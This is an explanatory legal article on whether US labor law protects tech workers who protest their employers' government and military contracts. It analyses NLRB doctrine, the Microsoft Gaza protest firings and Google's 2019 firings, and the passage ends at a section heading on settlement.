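# Whether US labor law protects tech workers who protest their employers' contracts

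## How US labor law protects workers who act together

The National Labor Relations Act, a 1935 federal law, governs unions and collective action in most private US workplaces. It forbids employers from punishing employees for acting together to improve their working lives. Since the late 2010s, employees of Google, Microsoft and other technology companies have acted together for a somewhat different purpose, petitioning and demonstrating against their employers' contracts with border agencies, armed forces and foreign governments. Some of them lost their jobs, and lawyers still dispute whether the Act protects them.

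In a simple version of the problem, three hundred engineers at a cloud-computing company sign a petition asking it to stop selling services to a border agency. The company keeps the customer and fires the engineer who wrote the petition.

The First Amendment does not protect this engineer from dismissal, because it restrains the government and the employer is a private company. Selling to a government agency does not make the company part of the government. Private employers in the United States can ordinarily dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, and no general federal law forbids dismissing them for their political opinions. The engineer therefore needs a statute that does offer protection, and the Act is the obvious one to consider.

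### The right and the prohibition

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions and bargain through them. It also covers "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". If workers petition without a union, their legal protection depends on the phrase "other mutual aid or protection". Under Section 8(a)(1), employers may not "interfere with, restrain, or coerce employees" who use their Section 7 rights.

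The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the Act. Below, "the Board" means only the body of up to five members who decide the agency's cases. Firing workers for protected activity is the plainest violation of Section 8(a)(1), but the NLRB's *Interfering with employee rights (Section 7 & 8(a)(1))* lists many others, including threats, coercive questioning and spying. If the Act protects the petition, a manager who threatens the signers, or who does something out of the ordinary to watch them organize, breaks the law even if nobody loses a job.

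Employees do not need a union to have these rights. In the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, a collection of the agency's past cases, workers often acted together just by writing a letter or signing a petition. Staff at an urgent care center wrote anonymously to the owner, asking him to reconsider a 10% pay cut. Within a month, the center had fired two of the people who wrote and edited the letter, and the Board ordered full back pay and offers of reinstatement. In another case, several dozen welders on temporary visas signed a petition about their living conditions and irregular hours. The man who delivered it said he lost his job 20 minutes later, and he eventually settled for about $13,000.

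All of these people were complaining about how an employer treated them, but the engineers in the example are complaining about a customer. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether such a protest has the purpose Section 7 requires.

A case like theirs comes down to five questions:

- Does the Act cover this person as an employee?
- Was the action concerted?
- Was its purpose mutual aid or protection?
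- Did the protesters forfeit protection by the way they went about it?
- Did the employer punish the person because of the protest, or for some other reason?

A worker must meet every requirement for protection. For a petition, the requirement that the action be "concerted" is usually easy to meet. The National Labor Relations Board treats an action as concerted if an employee takes it with other employees or on their authority, and not solely on his or her own behalf. One person acting alone can also qualify by trying to start group action or by bringing a group's complaint to management. An engineer who writes privately to the chief executive about a crisis of conscience therefore has a weak claim. The claim is much stronger if the engineer posts the letter to a mailing list and asks colleagues to sign, even if few do.

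It is also illegal to fire a worker to prevent her from acting with co-workers. When the research firm Parexel fired a nurse to keep her from discussing her complaints of favoritism with co-workers, the Board found the firing unlawful even though she had not yet talked to them.

### Who counts as an employee

Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, independent contractors, supervisors, and people who work for the government itself have no Section 7 rights. Neither do airline and railroad employees, who come under a separate law. Highly trained professionals do have these rights, so a doctorate or a large salary does not put an engineer outside the Act.

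The exclusion of supervisors matters most for engineers who lead teams. A supervisor is anyone with authority to perform any one of 12 functions, such as hiring, disciplining, assigning or "responsibly" directing other employees, if doing so takes independent judgment. Job title does not determine who qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Authority to effectively recommend such actions also counts, so a team leader who does not formally approve promotions may still be a supervisor if the company regularly follows their advice on them.

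In 2001 the Supreme Court rejected part of the Board's earlier test for who counts as a supervisor, and the Board responded in 2006 with *Oakwood Healthcare*. That decision is the background to the Congressional Research Service's *The Definition of “Supervisor” Under the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)*. Under *Oakwood*, assigning work means setting someone's place, hours or significant overall duties, and telling a colleague which task to do next does not count. Directing others "responsibly" means being accountable for their work and facing some consequence if they do it badly. Judgment is not independent if detailed instructions determine the result.

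Under that test, a technical lead who reviews code and hands out bug reports is probably still an employee. An engineering manager who decides ratings and hires people is a supervisor, so the company can fire that manager for signing the petition. Many roles in between are hard to classify, but the side that calls someone a supervisor has to prove it.

Supervisors do keep one narrow protection: an employer may not punish them for refusing to break the Act. The Texas Dental Association fired a supervisor who would not name the employees behind an anonymous petition against top management, and the Board found the firing unlawful. She and another former employee later settled for a combined $900,000.

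The Act does not expressly exclude managers who are not supervisors, but the Supreme Court excluded them in *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974). The exclusion covers people who shape the employer's policies or use real discretion in carrying them out. The Act therefore probably does not protect someone senior enough to decide which customers the company pursues, even if they join other workers in protesting a contract.

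"Contract staff" can refer to independent contractors or to employees of a staffing firm. A freelancer who is truly in business alone is an independent contractor and has no claim under the Act. A tester on a staffing firm's payroll is an employee of that firm, and the Act protects the tester against it. The tester can also act together with the client company's engineers, because the statutory term "employee" is not limited to one employer's workforce. A claim against the client company is harder, and may depend on whether it shares control over the tester's working conditions.

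### The path of a case

The NLRB can investigate an employer only after someone files a charge, which is an accusation that the agency must then look into. The Act allows six months from the event to file one. Punishing an employee for filing a charge is unlawful.

Staff at a regional office gather evidence and take statements on the charge, and the regional director decides whether it has merit. In novel or significant cases, lawyers at the Division of Advice in Washington review the findings first. They work for the General Counsel, the agency's chief prosecutor, and send the regional office instructions in memos that don't bind the Board. A case about a petition against a government contract might well go to them.

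This stage typically takes 7 to 14 weeks, though some cases take much longer, according to the NLRB's *Investigate Charges*. That estimate looks optimistic for 2026, because William Cowen, then the head of the agency's regional operations, told labor lawyers that the agency had over 17,000 open investigations, 10,000 of them more than six months old (Bloomberg Government, *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says*).

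The backlog has also changed what a worker must do after filing a charge. In December 2025, Cowen, then acting General Counsel, told regional offices in *New Agency Wide Docketing Protocol* (2025) to ask the worker for a timeline, documents and a list of witnesses within two weeks of filing. If the worker does not respond, the office may dismiss the charge. Most charges that pass this step then wait on a list until an investigator is free. According to Labor Relations Update's *Beating the Backlog* (2026), the agency maintains that the protocol does not change the standard for dismissal. That may be legally correct, but an engineer who has just lost access to the company's email and chat could struggle to gather this evidence in two weeks.

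If the regional office finds that a charge has merit, it tries to settle the case. If that fails, it issues a complaint, the formal accusation that leads to a hearing. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and issues a decision, which either side can challenge before the Board. The losing side can then ask a federal appeals court to review the Board's decision. The Board cannot enforce its own orders, so when an employer refuses to comply, it must also ask a federal appeals court to enforce them.

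If the office finds no merit, it asks the worker to withdraw the charge and dismisses it if the worker does not. The worker then has two weeks to appeal to the General Counsel's office in Washington. Reversals are rare, according to Law360's *NLRB Offices Pursue Charges At Varying Rates, Data Show* (2022). The Act (text on OpenJurist) gives the General Counsel "final authority" over investigating charges and issuing complaints, and no court reviews a decision to dismiss.

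The worker also cannot bring the same claim as a private lawsuit. Only the agency's prosecutors can bring an unfair labor practice case before the Board, and the Supreme Court has largely barred state courts from ruling on conduct that the Act arguably covers. A fired engineer with a good argument about the meaning of Section 7 may therefore never get to make it before a judge if the agency's general counsel is not persuaded.

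This also helps explain how a legal question can stay open for years. The NLRB's *Unfair Labor Practice Charges Filed Each Year* shows that more than half of charges are withdrawn or dismissed. Most charges with merit settle. Neither a settlement nor a dismissal creates a precedent.

### What a worker can win

A fired worker who wins can get the job back, with back pay minus what the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime. The employer must also post a notice promising not to break the law again. The Board cannot fine the company or award punitive damages. For a well-paid engineer who finds a similar job within a month or two, the back pay could be small and do little to deter a very large company.

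In *Thryv* (2022), the Board went further and ordered employers to cover other direct or foreseeable financial losses. Several employers have challenged that remedy in the appeals courts, with some success, and the current General Counsel wants the Board to reconsider it.

Delay weakens the remedies further. The agency can ask a federal district court for a temporary order reinstating a worker while the case is pending, but the General Counsel must approve the request and the Board must authorize it. Without such an order, the wait can last years. In *Lion Elastomers*, a dispute over a worker's conduct during protected activity, the Board issued its second decision in 2023, an appeals court threw it out in 2024, and the Board decided the case for a third time in September 2026.

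### Who runs the agency in late 2026

Much therefore depends on who serves as General Counsel and who sits on the Board. Crystal Carey, President Trump's appointee, has been General Counsel since January 7, 2026. The Board regained its quorum of three the same day, according to the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). It had been unable to decide cases for almost a year. When James Macy joined in August, the Board had three Republicans (chairman James Murphy, Scott Mayer and Macy) and one Democrat, David Prouty, according to Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026). The fifth seat was vacant, and no current member's term ends before December 2027, according to Frantz Ward's *With Recent NLRB Confirmations, the Table Is Set for Reconsideration* (2026).

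The Board has customarily overruled its own precedents only with at least three votes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026), and the third Republican gives the party those votes. The Republicans used them on September 23 in the third *Lion Elastomers* decision, which Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026) describes as a return to a test more favorable to employers.

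Under the Act, the President may remove a Board member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended such protections at independent agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). The Board has four members, so two departures would again leave it unable to rule.

Carey (2026), whose stated priority is the backlog, reported in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* that since January the staff had finished investigating 9,247 of the cases she inherited, more than half of those awaiting a decision. That figure does not show how the cases ended. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calculated in *The NLRB Is Throwing Out Charges* (2026) that from January 2025 to April 2026 the agency dismissed 67.4% of the charges that workers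 filed against employers, 10.7 percentage points more than in 2024. The calculation leaves out withdrawn charges, and workers' charges have long had a high failure rate, partly because some concern matters outside the agency's jurisdiction, so it does not prove that good cases are being lost. Still, the dismissal rate for workers' charges against unions barely changed over the same period, which makes a general decline in the quality of charges a less convincing explanation for the increase.

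According to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB General Counsel Issues Updated Case Handling Guidance* (2026), Carey has also told regional offices to approve lawful settlements readily and does not intend to challenge a 2019 decision that lets employers restrict the use of their computer systems for Section 7 purposes. That decision probably matters to engineers who circulate a petition on company chat. The precedents she wants the Board to revisit include *Miller Plastic* (2023), which defines concerted action broadly, but regional offices must keep applying it until the Board overrules it.

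Her list of targets includes no decision on the meaning of "mutual aid or protection", but the General Counsel's office has shifted its position on that part of Section 7. In February 2025, the office rescinded a 2021 memo that had promised to enforce it vigorously, according to the NLRB's *General Counsel Memos*.

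## Whether a protest against a contract is for "mutual aid or protection"

Section 7 protects employees who act together to improve their lot as employees, but people who protest a contract are usually concerned about others as well. The leading case on how closely a protest must relate to employees' own jobs is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978).

Eastex made paper products in Silsbee, Texas. In 1974, officers of the union there wrote a four-part newsletter to build support before contract negotiations. Two parts were about the union. In one of the others, the officers urged workers to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which stopped unions from negotiating compulsory membership, to the Texas constitution. In the other, they criticized the President's veto of a higher federal minimum wage and asked workers to register to vote. The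 company barred employees from handing out the newsletter on its property, even in nonworking areas and on their own time, because its personnel director could not see what the two political parts had to do with the company's relationship with the union.

Eastex argued that Section 7 covers only disputes with one's own employer, over matters that the employer can change. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. It held that employees keep their protection when they seek to improve their lot "through channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship", for example by appealing to legislators. Eastex's workers already earned more than the vetoed minimum wage, but the Court accepted the Board's view that the minimum wage influences the wages unions negotiate, and that workers who support others may get support in return.

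The Court also said that the link to employees' interests can become "so attenuated" that an activity is no longer for mutual aid or protection. It left the Board to find that point case by case, but said that calling an activity "political" does not settle the question, because almost any issue can seem political to someone.

*Eastex* helps contract protesters less than it might seem to. The paper workers in that case went outside their company to seek benefits for workers. Engineers who want their company to drop a border agency as a customer are appealing to their own employer, which plainly has the power to do it, and mainly for the benefit of other people. They still have to show how dropping the agency would help them as employees.

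### From the contract to the job

One answer is that what people have to build is part of their working conditions. An engineer may spend every working day on a project and feel partly responsible for its effects. The NLRB came close to recognizing that feeling in *Home Depot USA, Inc. and Antonio Morales Jr* (2024), a case about racism at a Minnesota store. It wrote that when an employer lets racist treatment of customers continue, employees may reasonably feel "implicated in" it. But this was a supporting point in a footnote, and the staff had also changed how they worked, stepping in to serve customers of color before a hostile colleague could. The NLRB would have to go a good deal further to protect a cloud engineer who never meets the people a border agency detains.

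The objection to protecting such protests is that managerial policy belongs to the employer. In *Lutheran Social Service of Minnesota* (1980), the Board treated social workers' demands about client care as unprotected because it considered them a protest about the quality of the employer's product. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, relied on that decision in *Ampersand Publishing, LLC v. National Labor Relations Board* (2012). It also quoted a Board member's remark that factory workers may care a great deal about the goods they make, but "the nature of those goods is not a condition of employment".

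Democratic as well as Republican Board members have supported the doctrine. In *National Dance Institute* (2016), a dance teacher said she had lost classes and then her job for protected activity. Three Democratic Board members upheld the dismissal of her claim (NLRB 2016). NLRB prosecutors now cite the case to argue that the law doesn't protect employees who press an employer to serve its community better.

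The line between product and job is not always clear, though. In 1983, a federal appeals court held that health care workers who complain solely about patients' welfare are still protected if the situation relates to a working condition, and the Board quoted that passage in *Home Depot*. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school committee that was deciding whether to give the busing contract to a different company. The Board denied protection to the drivers who had raised only general safety concerns on the public's behalf. Their letters are uncomfortably close to a petition about the harm a cloud contract does to strangers.

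So this argument probably supports a request to be moved off a project better than it supports a demand that the company cancel the project, because the request concerns the engineer's own duties. The company could grant it and still sell to any customer.

Another argument is that some contracts harm colleagues. A company that sells to a border agency may employ people whose visas, or whose relatives' status, depend on the same government. In the NLRB's *American Federation for Children* (2023), an employee, Sarah Raybon, had rallied co-workers to support rehiring a former colleague who was waiting for her work authorization to be renewed. A judge found this unprotected, but the Board reversed and overruled a 2019 decision the judge had relied on.

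Raybon, however, wanted her employer to give someone a job, whereas engineers who oppose a border contract are objecting to what a government may do to their colleagues outside work with tools that the company supplies. The engineers would have a better case if they could point to effects on the job, such as colleagues who cannot travel for work or who have to build a system used against their own families. The agency's prosecutors reversed their own position on this question over a petition by Google employees against work for the US border agency.

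One argument for protection is that a hated contract damages the company's reputation, which hurts its finances and eventually its employees' pay. *Eastex* seems to support this, since the minimum wage also affected the paper workers' pay only indirectly, but the newsletter in that case was about wages. Almost every product and customer affects a company's profits. If an effect on profits were enough, employees could treat any business decision as a working condition, and few decisions would still count as managerial policy.

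### One work-related aim among several

Most petitions have more than one aim. A group that wants a contract cancelled, for example, may also want protection for colleagues who speak up. The Board decided in *Home Depot* that one work-related aim is enough for a protest to count as "mutual aid or protection".

The employee in that case worked in the flooring department of a store in New Brighton, Minnesota, and had written "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on their orange work apron. For months, the employee and several co-workers complained to managers about a colleague's racist behavior. In February 2021, someone twice vandalized a Black History Month display in the break room. With co-workers' encouragement, the employee emailed a manager to ask for a storewide discussion. Managers then said that the letters broke the dress code and that the employee had to remove them. The employee refused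 and resigned, telling managers that nothing had happened in six months.

An administrative law judge dismissed the case, partly because nobody had shown that the staff discussed wearing the letters. The Board reversed the dismissal by three votes to one. It held that one person's act is concerted if it is a "logical outgrowth" of what a group has already done, even if the group never authorized it. The refusal to remove the letters in February grew out of the complaints about racism in the store.

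The Board relied on the same history to decide both whether the action was concerted and what its purpose was. The complaints were about working conditions, and the employee had told managers that the letters were the best way to show support for people of color at the store. The Board judges purpose objectively, from the circumstances rather than from private motives. It also held that an action is protected if any one of its objectives is, and that it is "immaterial" whether other objectives predominate.

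Marvin Kaplan, who dissented, thought a reasonable observer would have connected the letters with police violence. George Floyd had been murdered less than seven miles away, three months before the employee was hired.

Tech workers might be able to rely on *Home Depot*. If engineers had complained for months about being assigned to military work without warning, and one of them then put up a poster against the military contract, the poster might be protected as a "logical outgrowth" of those complaints, even if it didn't mention assignments. Without the earlier complaints, this argument would have no basis.

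The D.C. Circuit was less willing to protect employees with mixed aims in *Ampersand*. Journalists at the Santa Barbara News-Press had accused its owner of interfering with the news. They demanded a separation between the paper's business side and its newsroom, the return of editors who had resigned, recognition of their union, and a contract covering pay and hours. They also asked readers to cancel their subscriptions. The company fired nine union supporters, six of them for joining a protest where employees hung "Cancel Your Newspaper Today" banners from a highway footbridge.

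The Board had sided with the journalists, reasoning that limits on their autonomy and threats to their professional ethics affected them as employees. An engineer might make a similar argument about a military contract. The court threw out the Board's decision, finding that the campaign focused on control over the news and had barely raised pay and hours. It held that employees cannot gain protection by "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

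How far this ruling reaches beyond newspapers is debatable. The court relied first on the publisher's First Amendment right to decide what it prints, and a cloud company choosing its customers is in a different position. But the court also said that ordinary labor law, including the rule on managerial policy, supported the same result, and that reasoning would apply to any employer. It said mixed goals pose a "conundrum" and gave no general test for them. The Supreme Court had left a similar question undecided in a footnote to *Eastex*.

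An employer that loses before the Board may appeal to the D.C. Circuit no matter where the dispute arose. That court decided *Ampersand*, so a tech workers' petition that satisfies the Board may still fail on appeal if its work-related demand looks like an afterthought.

*Home Depot* went to a different court, the Eighth Circuit, which vacated the Board's order and sent the case back in *Home Depot U.S.A. v. NLRB* (November 6, 2025). The court assumed, without deciding, that Section 7 protected the refusal to remove the letters, and called the question "a difficult Section 7 issue". The company won on a separate defense, "special circumstances", which lets an employer restrict even protected messages for a strong enough business reason. Unrest after Floyd's murder had twice closed the New Brighton store, and looters had hit another shop in the same center.

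The court therefore left the Board's rule on mixed aims in place, although one passage suggests the judges had little sympathy for it. They called the administrative law judge's view that the letters had too little to do with the workplace "a reasonable accommodation" of the interests involved. The special circumstances were specific to one store, one uniform and one period, so they would not obviously help a company that fires an engineer over an internal petition.

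### The Microsoft firings

In 2021 the agency's prosecutors were inclined to read the purpose requirement broadly. Peter Sung Ohr, then acting General Counsel, wrote in memo GC 21-03 that employees' political and social advocacy can qualify even if the employees have not spelled out its connection to their jobs. His examples included protests against a sudden crackdown on undocumented immigrants. After the office rescinded that memo in February 2025, it approached the question quite differently in the Microsoft case.

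The dispute began with the war in Gaza. On May 15, 2024, Microsoft employees and an outside group, No Tech for Apartheid, launched a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. In a petition, they called on the company to end its Azure contracts with the Israeli government. They also asked it to keep Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff and their allies safe, which included protecting employees who used its platforms to speak up or raise money for Palestinians. The employee who later brought the case helped launch the campaign and circulated the petition, and Microsoft did not punish the employee for either.

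In October 2024, No Azure for Apartheid held an event at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, which the campaign's Action Network page, *Microsoft*, describes as a lunchtime vigil and fundraiser. On October 24, Microsoft fired two employees, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, over the event. The NLRB docket, *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), dates the charge to April 22, 2025, two days before the six-month filing deadline.

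The Seattle regional office asked the Division of Advice for guidance, and the Division replied on July 10, 2026, in the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). The Division's lawyers described a bigger event than the campaign did, with a walkout, speakers, sound amplification and a large crowd in addition to the vigil and fundraiser. The calendar invitation went to all employees, and organizers also advertised the event publicly. Security staff told the organizers beforehand to move it to nearby public property because the company had not authorized it, outsiders had been invited and an outside organization was sponsoring it. The organizers held it on campus anyway. Microsoft said it fired the two for breaking company policy and disregarding security's instructions.

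The Division concluded that the event was not for mutual aid or protection. In its view, the organizers wanted to draw attention to Gaza, raise money for humanitarian relief and make Microsoft cut ties with Israel. The event's only connection to working conditions was that its invitation linked to an online toolkit, which linked to the five-month-old petition, where one demand concerned employees' safety. The Division accepted that one protected objective is enough under *Home Depot*, but it did not think these links made employees' safety an objective of the event. It cited *Ampersand* for comparison.

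The employee who brought the charge had also made the reputation argument. The Division found the link to pay and benefits too remote, and added that efforts to change a business's direction or product fall outside Section 7 even if they happen to affect the business's finances. It also rejected an argument based on Microsoft's requirement that employees take part in diversity and inclusion efforts, because nothing suggested the event was meant to change that requirement.

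They found too little evidence that the stated reason for the firings was a pretext for an unlawful one. Microsoft had shown no hostility to the petition and had earlier disciplined the employee only for unprotected posts.

On these facts, the conclusion is defensible even under *Home Depot*. The store employee had explained the connection to working conditions directly to managers, and there is no sign that anyone at Microsoft did the same. But the Division's reasoning is thin on the campaign's history. The Board considers the circumstances around an action, and employees do not have to state the connection at the time. The same campaign had already asked for protection for employees' speech. The lawyers treated that history mainly as a matter of hyperlinks and did not say whether the May demand was still an active complaint in October.

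They also did not decide whether the petition was protected. They said only that some of the employee's earlier communications were "arguably protected." The advice therefore doesn't establish that employers may fire people for signing a petition.

Such advice does not bind the Board, but it was close to final for the employee who brought the charge, because the Division told the regional office to dismiss the charge unless the employee withdrew it. Other regional offices are likely to follow the advice in similar cases. A future General Counsel could take a different view, but that would not help anyone whose six months to file had already run out.

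The Division also reported in a footnote that the General Counsel thinks the Board decided *Home Depot* wrongly and plans to ask the Board to overturn it when a suitable case comes up. With three Republicans on the Board, that request has a realistic chance of succeeding. Overturning *Home Depot* would not necessarily end the rule on mixed aims, however, because the Board took that rule from its 2014 decision in *Fresh & Easy Neighborhood Market*, which it would also have to address.

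The agency released the advice at the end of August 2026, and *NLRB Atty OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* (Campbell, 2026) reported it on August 31. Lawyers who represent employers welcomed it. Those writing at Labor Relations Update reasonably concluded that a real workplace demand must be an objective of the protest itself and not "merely an afterthought".

Redmond (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took the advice to mean that protests do not necessarily have "blanket protection" when they concern social causes unrelated to the workplace. Few would dispute this, but it is hard to decide when a cause is unrelated to the workplace, particularly when the protesters build the product at issue.

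### Three wordings of one petition

Much may depend on the wording, as an invented example shows. Suppose the three hundred engineers who want their cloud company to stop serving a border agency have not previously complained about working conditions.

If the workers' petition says only "Drop the contract", they will probably lose under either approach. *Home Depot* requires at least one objective connected to their working lives, and neither the petition nor its background shows one. Under the Microsoft advice, the petition is an attempt to set the direction of the business. The workers could argue that the contract frightens immigrant colleagues, but they would be better off saying so in the petition than first raising it after someone has been fired.

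Suppose instead that they write "Drop the contract, and until then let any of us decline to work on it". Under *Home Depot* they have a good case, because the second demand is about their own duties, and it does not matter if they care more about the first. The Microsoft advice is harder to apply. The work-related demand is now in the petition itself, which removes the Division's main reason for discounting it. But a prosecutor who finds *Ampersand* persuasive could still call the second demand a cover for the first. The engineers could answer with evidence that people had asked for reassignment and managers had refused. Even if they win, the Act would protect them for making the request, but not necessarily for stopping work on the project without permission.

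The safest wording is "Do not discipline colleagues for talking about the contract", though it leaves out what the engineers most wanted to say. Discipline is a working condition on almost any reading, so this petition should qualify under *Home Depot*. It probably qualifies under the Microsoft advice too, since the Division objected only that the October event had too little connection to a demand of this kind. The company could reply that the engineers are asking for a right to make unprotected political statements on its systems. It may be entitled to refuse, but firing them for asking would be much harder to defend.

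## Google's 2019 speech rules and firings, and how the employer's real reason is judged

When an employer fires a worker who was involved in a petition, it usually says that the worker broke a rule, for example by opening files without a business reason. If the petition is protected, the Board uses a test from its 1980 decision in *Wright Line* to decide whether the petition or the alleged violation led to the firing.

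### Finding the real reason

According to Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026), the agency's prosecutors must first show that the employee took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer's hostility to it contributed to the firing. The employer can still win by proving that it would have fired the person anyway. The Supreme Court approved this division of the burden of proof in 1983.

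Few managers put their hostility in writing, so the Board often infers it from the circumstances. A firing soon after a petition is suspicious, as is an explanation that keeps changing. Selective enforcement, where the employer applies a rule only to people who protest, is often the best evidence that the stated reason is a pretext.

Suppose the engineer who wrote a protected petition had also opened sales files unrelated to her projects, and the company fired her under a rule against doing so. If the company had ignored forty colleagues who did the same, the rule looks like a pretext. The company then can't prove that it would have fired her anyway, because it didn't act on the reason it gave. But if it had fired two engineers for the same thing a year earlier, and neither had protested about anything, it would probably win even if her manager hated the petition.

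Two 2026 rulings on employers' stated reasons for firing workers reached opposite results. In March, the Board's Republican members reversed a judge who had found that a New York hospital used a pretext to fire a union supporter. They found that the hospital had proved it would have fired her anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Labor Board Backs Hospital Firing Despite Protected Activity* (2026). In May, the D.C. Circuit rejected a Vermont software company's shifting explanations for firing four employees involved in creating and sharing a salary spreadsheet. The court enforced part of the Board's order against the company, according to the NLRB (2026).

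An employer is in a stronger position if it can show from the start that it fired a worker only for unprotected speech. In 2017, Google fired the engineer James Damore over a memo that criticized its diversity programs and argued that biological differences partly explain why fewer women work in technology. Google told him it was firing him only for the passages that stereotyped women. The Division of Advice accepted that explanation in January 2018. It thought much of the memo was probably protected, but that the statements about biological differences were discriminatory and disruptive enough to lose protection. Damore withdrew his charge, so no judge reviewed that conclusion.

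*Wright Line* is less helpful when breaking the rule was part of the protest. If an engineer looks at a manager's calendar to find out about meetings with anti-union consultants, and the company openly fires him for looking, there is little dispute about the motive, and the main question is whether the Act protects looking at the calendar. Google's 2019 firings raised questions about both motive and protection.

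### When the rule itself is unlawful

A workplace rule can violate the Act even if the employer has never punished anyone under it. The current test comes from the Board's 2023 decision in *Stericycle*, which overruled a 2017 decision, *Boeing*, as the NLRB announced in *Board Adopts New Standard for Assessing Lawfulness of Work Rules*.

Under *Stericycle*, prosecutors must first show that employees could reasonably read the rule as discouraging them from using their rights. For example, SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says a broad rule against negative comments about the company might deter people from discussing their pay. The Board then presumes the rule is unlawful. To rebut that presumption, the employer must prove that the rule advances a lawful business interest and that a narrower rule would not, according to JD Supra (2023).

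This test may also help a fired worker. Under *Continental Group* (2011), punishing a worker under an unlawfully broad rule can be unlawful if the worker's conduct was protected or closely related to the concerns behind Section 7. The employer can still defend the punishment by proving that the conduct interfered with work and that this was why it punished the worker.

*Stericycle* still appears to be the law in late 2026, but it may not be for long, since Carey has asked the Board to overturn it in a case against Honeywell. The precedent that the Board's new majority reversed in September concerned workers' outbursts, not workplace rules, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026) predicts further reversals case by case over one to two years, because the Board has to wait for suitable disputes.

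Prosecutors are already using the test less. *NLRB Memo Signals Shift in Workplace Rule Enforcement* (Teachout, 2026) reports that Carey told regional offices in a March 2026 memo to scale back cases that rest only on the possibility that a rule might deter employees. An engineer who merely dislikes a speech policy therefore has little chance of getting the agency to challenge it, though one who was fired under the policy has a better chance.

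Rules about company technology fall under the more lenient 2019 precedent that Carey has left alone. The Board applied it when it upheld Tesla's limits on how employees used its technology at a New York plant where they were organizing, according to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*. A company may therefore have more freedom to restrict how employees use its chat system than what they discuss. It still cannot lawfully adopt or enforce such a restriction to stop them from organizing.

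### Google's guidelines and the notice of rights

Google had long encouraged employees to argue about almost anything on its internal forums. In August 2019, after more than a year of protests, it issued community guidelines that discouraged "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story" during the workday. It told employees that their main responsibility was to do the work they were hired for, not to debate "non-work topics".

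The guidelines did not specify whether a contract with a border agency counted as politics or work, and it could be both for an engineer whose code the agency might use. Under *Stericycle*, prosecutors could argue that employees would avoid the whole subject, including how it affects their assignments or their immigrant colleagues. Google could answer that it was discouraging disruption, not banning any topic. The *Boeing* test, which applied in 2019, would have made that defense easier.

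The next month, Google settled with the NLRB over a charge filed by Kevin Cernekee, a former engineer who said the company had punished him for comments on internal forums. Google agreed to post a notice telling employees that they could discuss pay, hours and working conditions with each other and with the press, and promising not to interfere. Google said the settlement did not concern political activity. The notice restated rights that employees already had under the Act, but it did not clarify whether a protest against a customer was about working conditions.

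California law also gives political activity some protection. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from making rules that forbid employees to take part in politics or that control their political activities. Section 1102 bars them from using the threat of dismissal to make employees adopt or abandon a political course of action. In 1979, the California Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Employees can sue under these sections without needing the NLRB's prosecutors to take up their case. A protest too political for Section 7 might therefore be protected in California, although it is unclear how far these sections protect a campaign inside a company against its own contracts. An employer could also argue that federal law displaces the state claim if Section 7 arguably covers the protest. It is doubtful that these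 sections would help an engineer who works in another state.

### The firings

In the summer of 2019, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman helped write a petition asking Google to promise not to work with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Immigration and Customs Enforcement or related agencies. About 1,500 employees signed it, according to Engadget's *NLRB expands its Google complaint for alleged retaliatory dismissals* (2021). The petition was mainly about the agencies' treatment of migrants, but its organizers said they were also acting for Google's many immigrant employees.

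Google's hiring of IRI Consultants, a firm known for helping companies avoid unions, gave employees a second cause for complaint that autumn. Laurence Berland, another engineer, signed up for updates to certain colleagues' calendars. He later testified that he wanted to learn what role the consultants played in the company's censorship of internal criticism, according to *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism* (Eidelson, 2021).

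Google put Berland and Rivers on leave, which led their colleagues to protest. On November 25, 2019, it fired them, along with Duke and Waldman. Supporters called them the "Thanksgiving Four". *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reported that Google, in an email to staff, cited "clear and repeated violations" of its data security policies and said the four had opened documents "outside the scope of their jobs". A spokeswoman said the company had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns or debating its activities.

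The four disputed this account, saying Google had fired them for organizing against the CBP work and for other workplace activism. They said that any of Google's more than 100,000 employees could have opened the documents, and that they had shared the information only inside the company. Google maintained that they had searched systematically for other people's work and distributed confidential business and client information.

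Google fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer, two weeks later. She had written a few lines of code that displayed the message "Googlers have the right to participate in protected concerted activities" when colleagues visited the consultants' website or Google's community guidelines. Google said she had abused privileged access to modify an internal security tool. Spiers said writing such notifications was part of her job.

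Her case is the hardest to classify. The message stated the law accurately and was fairly close to what Google had just promised in its own notice. But an employer has a real interest in controlling what its security staff add to colleagues' browsers. If other engineers had used the same tool for jokes or personal announcements, Google's treatment of them would have been important evidence.

### From complaint to settlement

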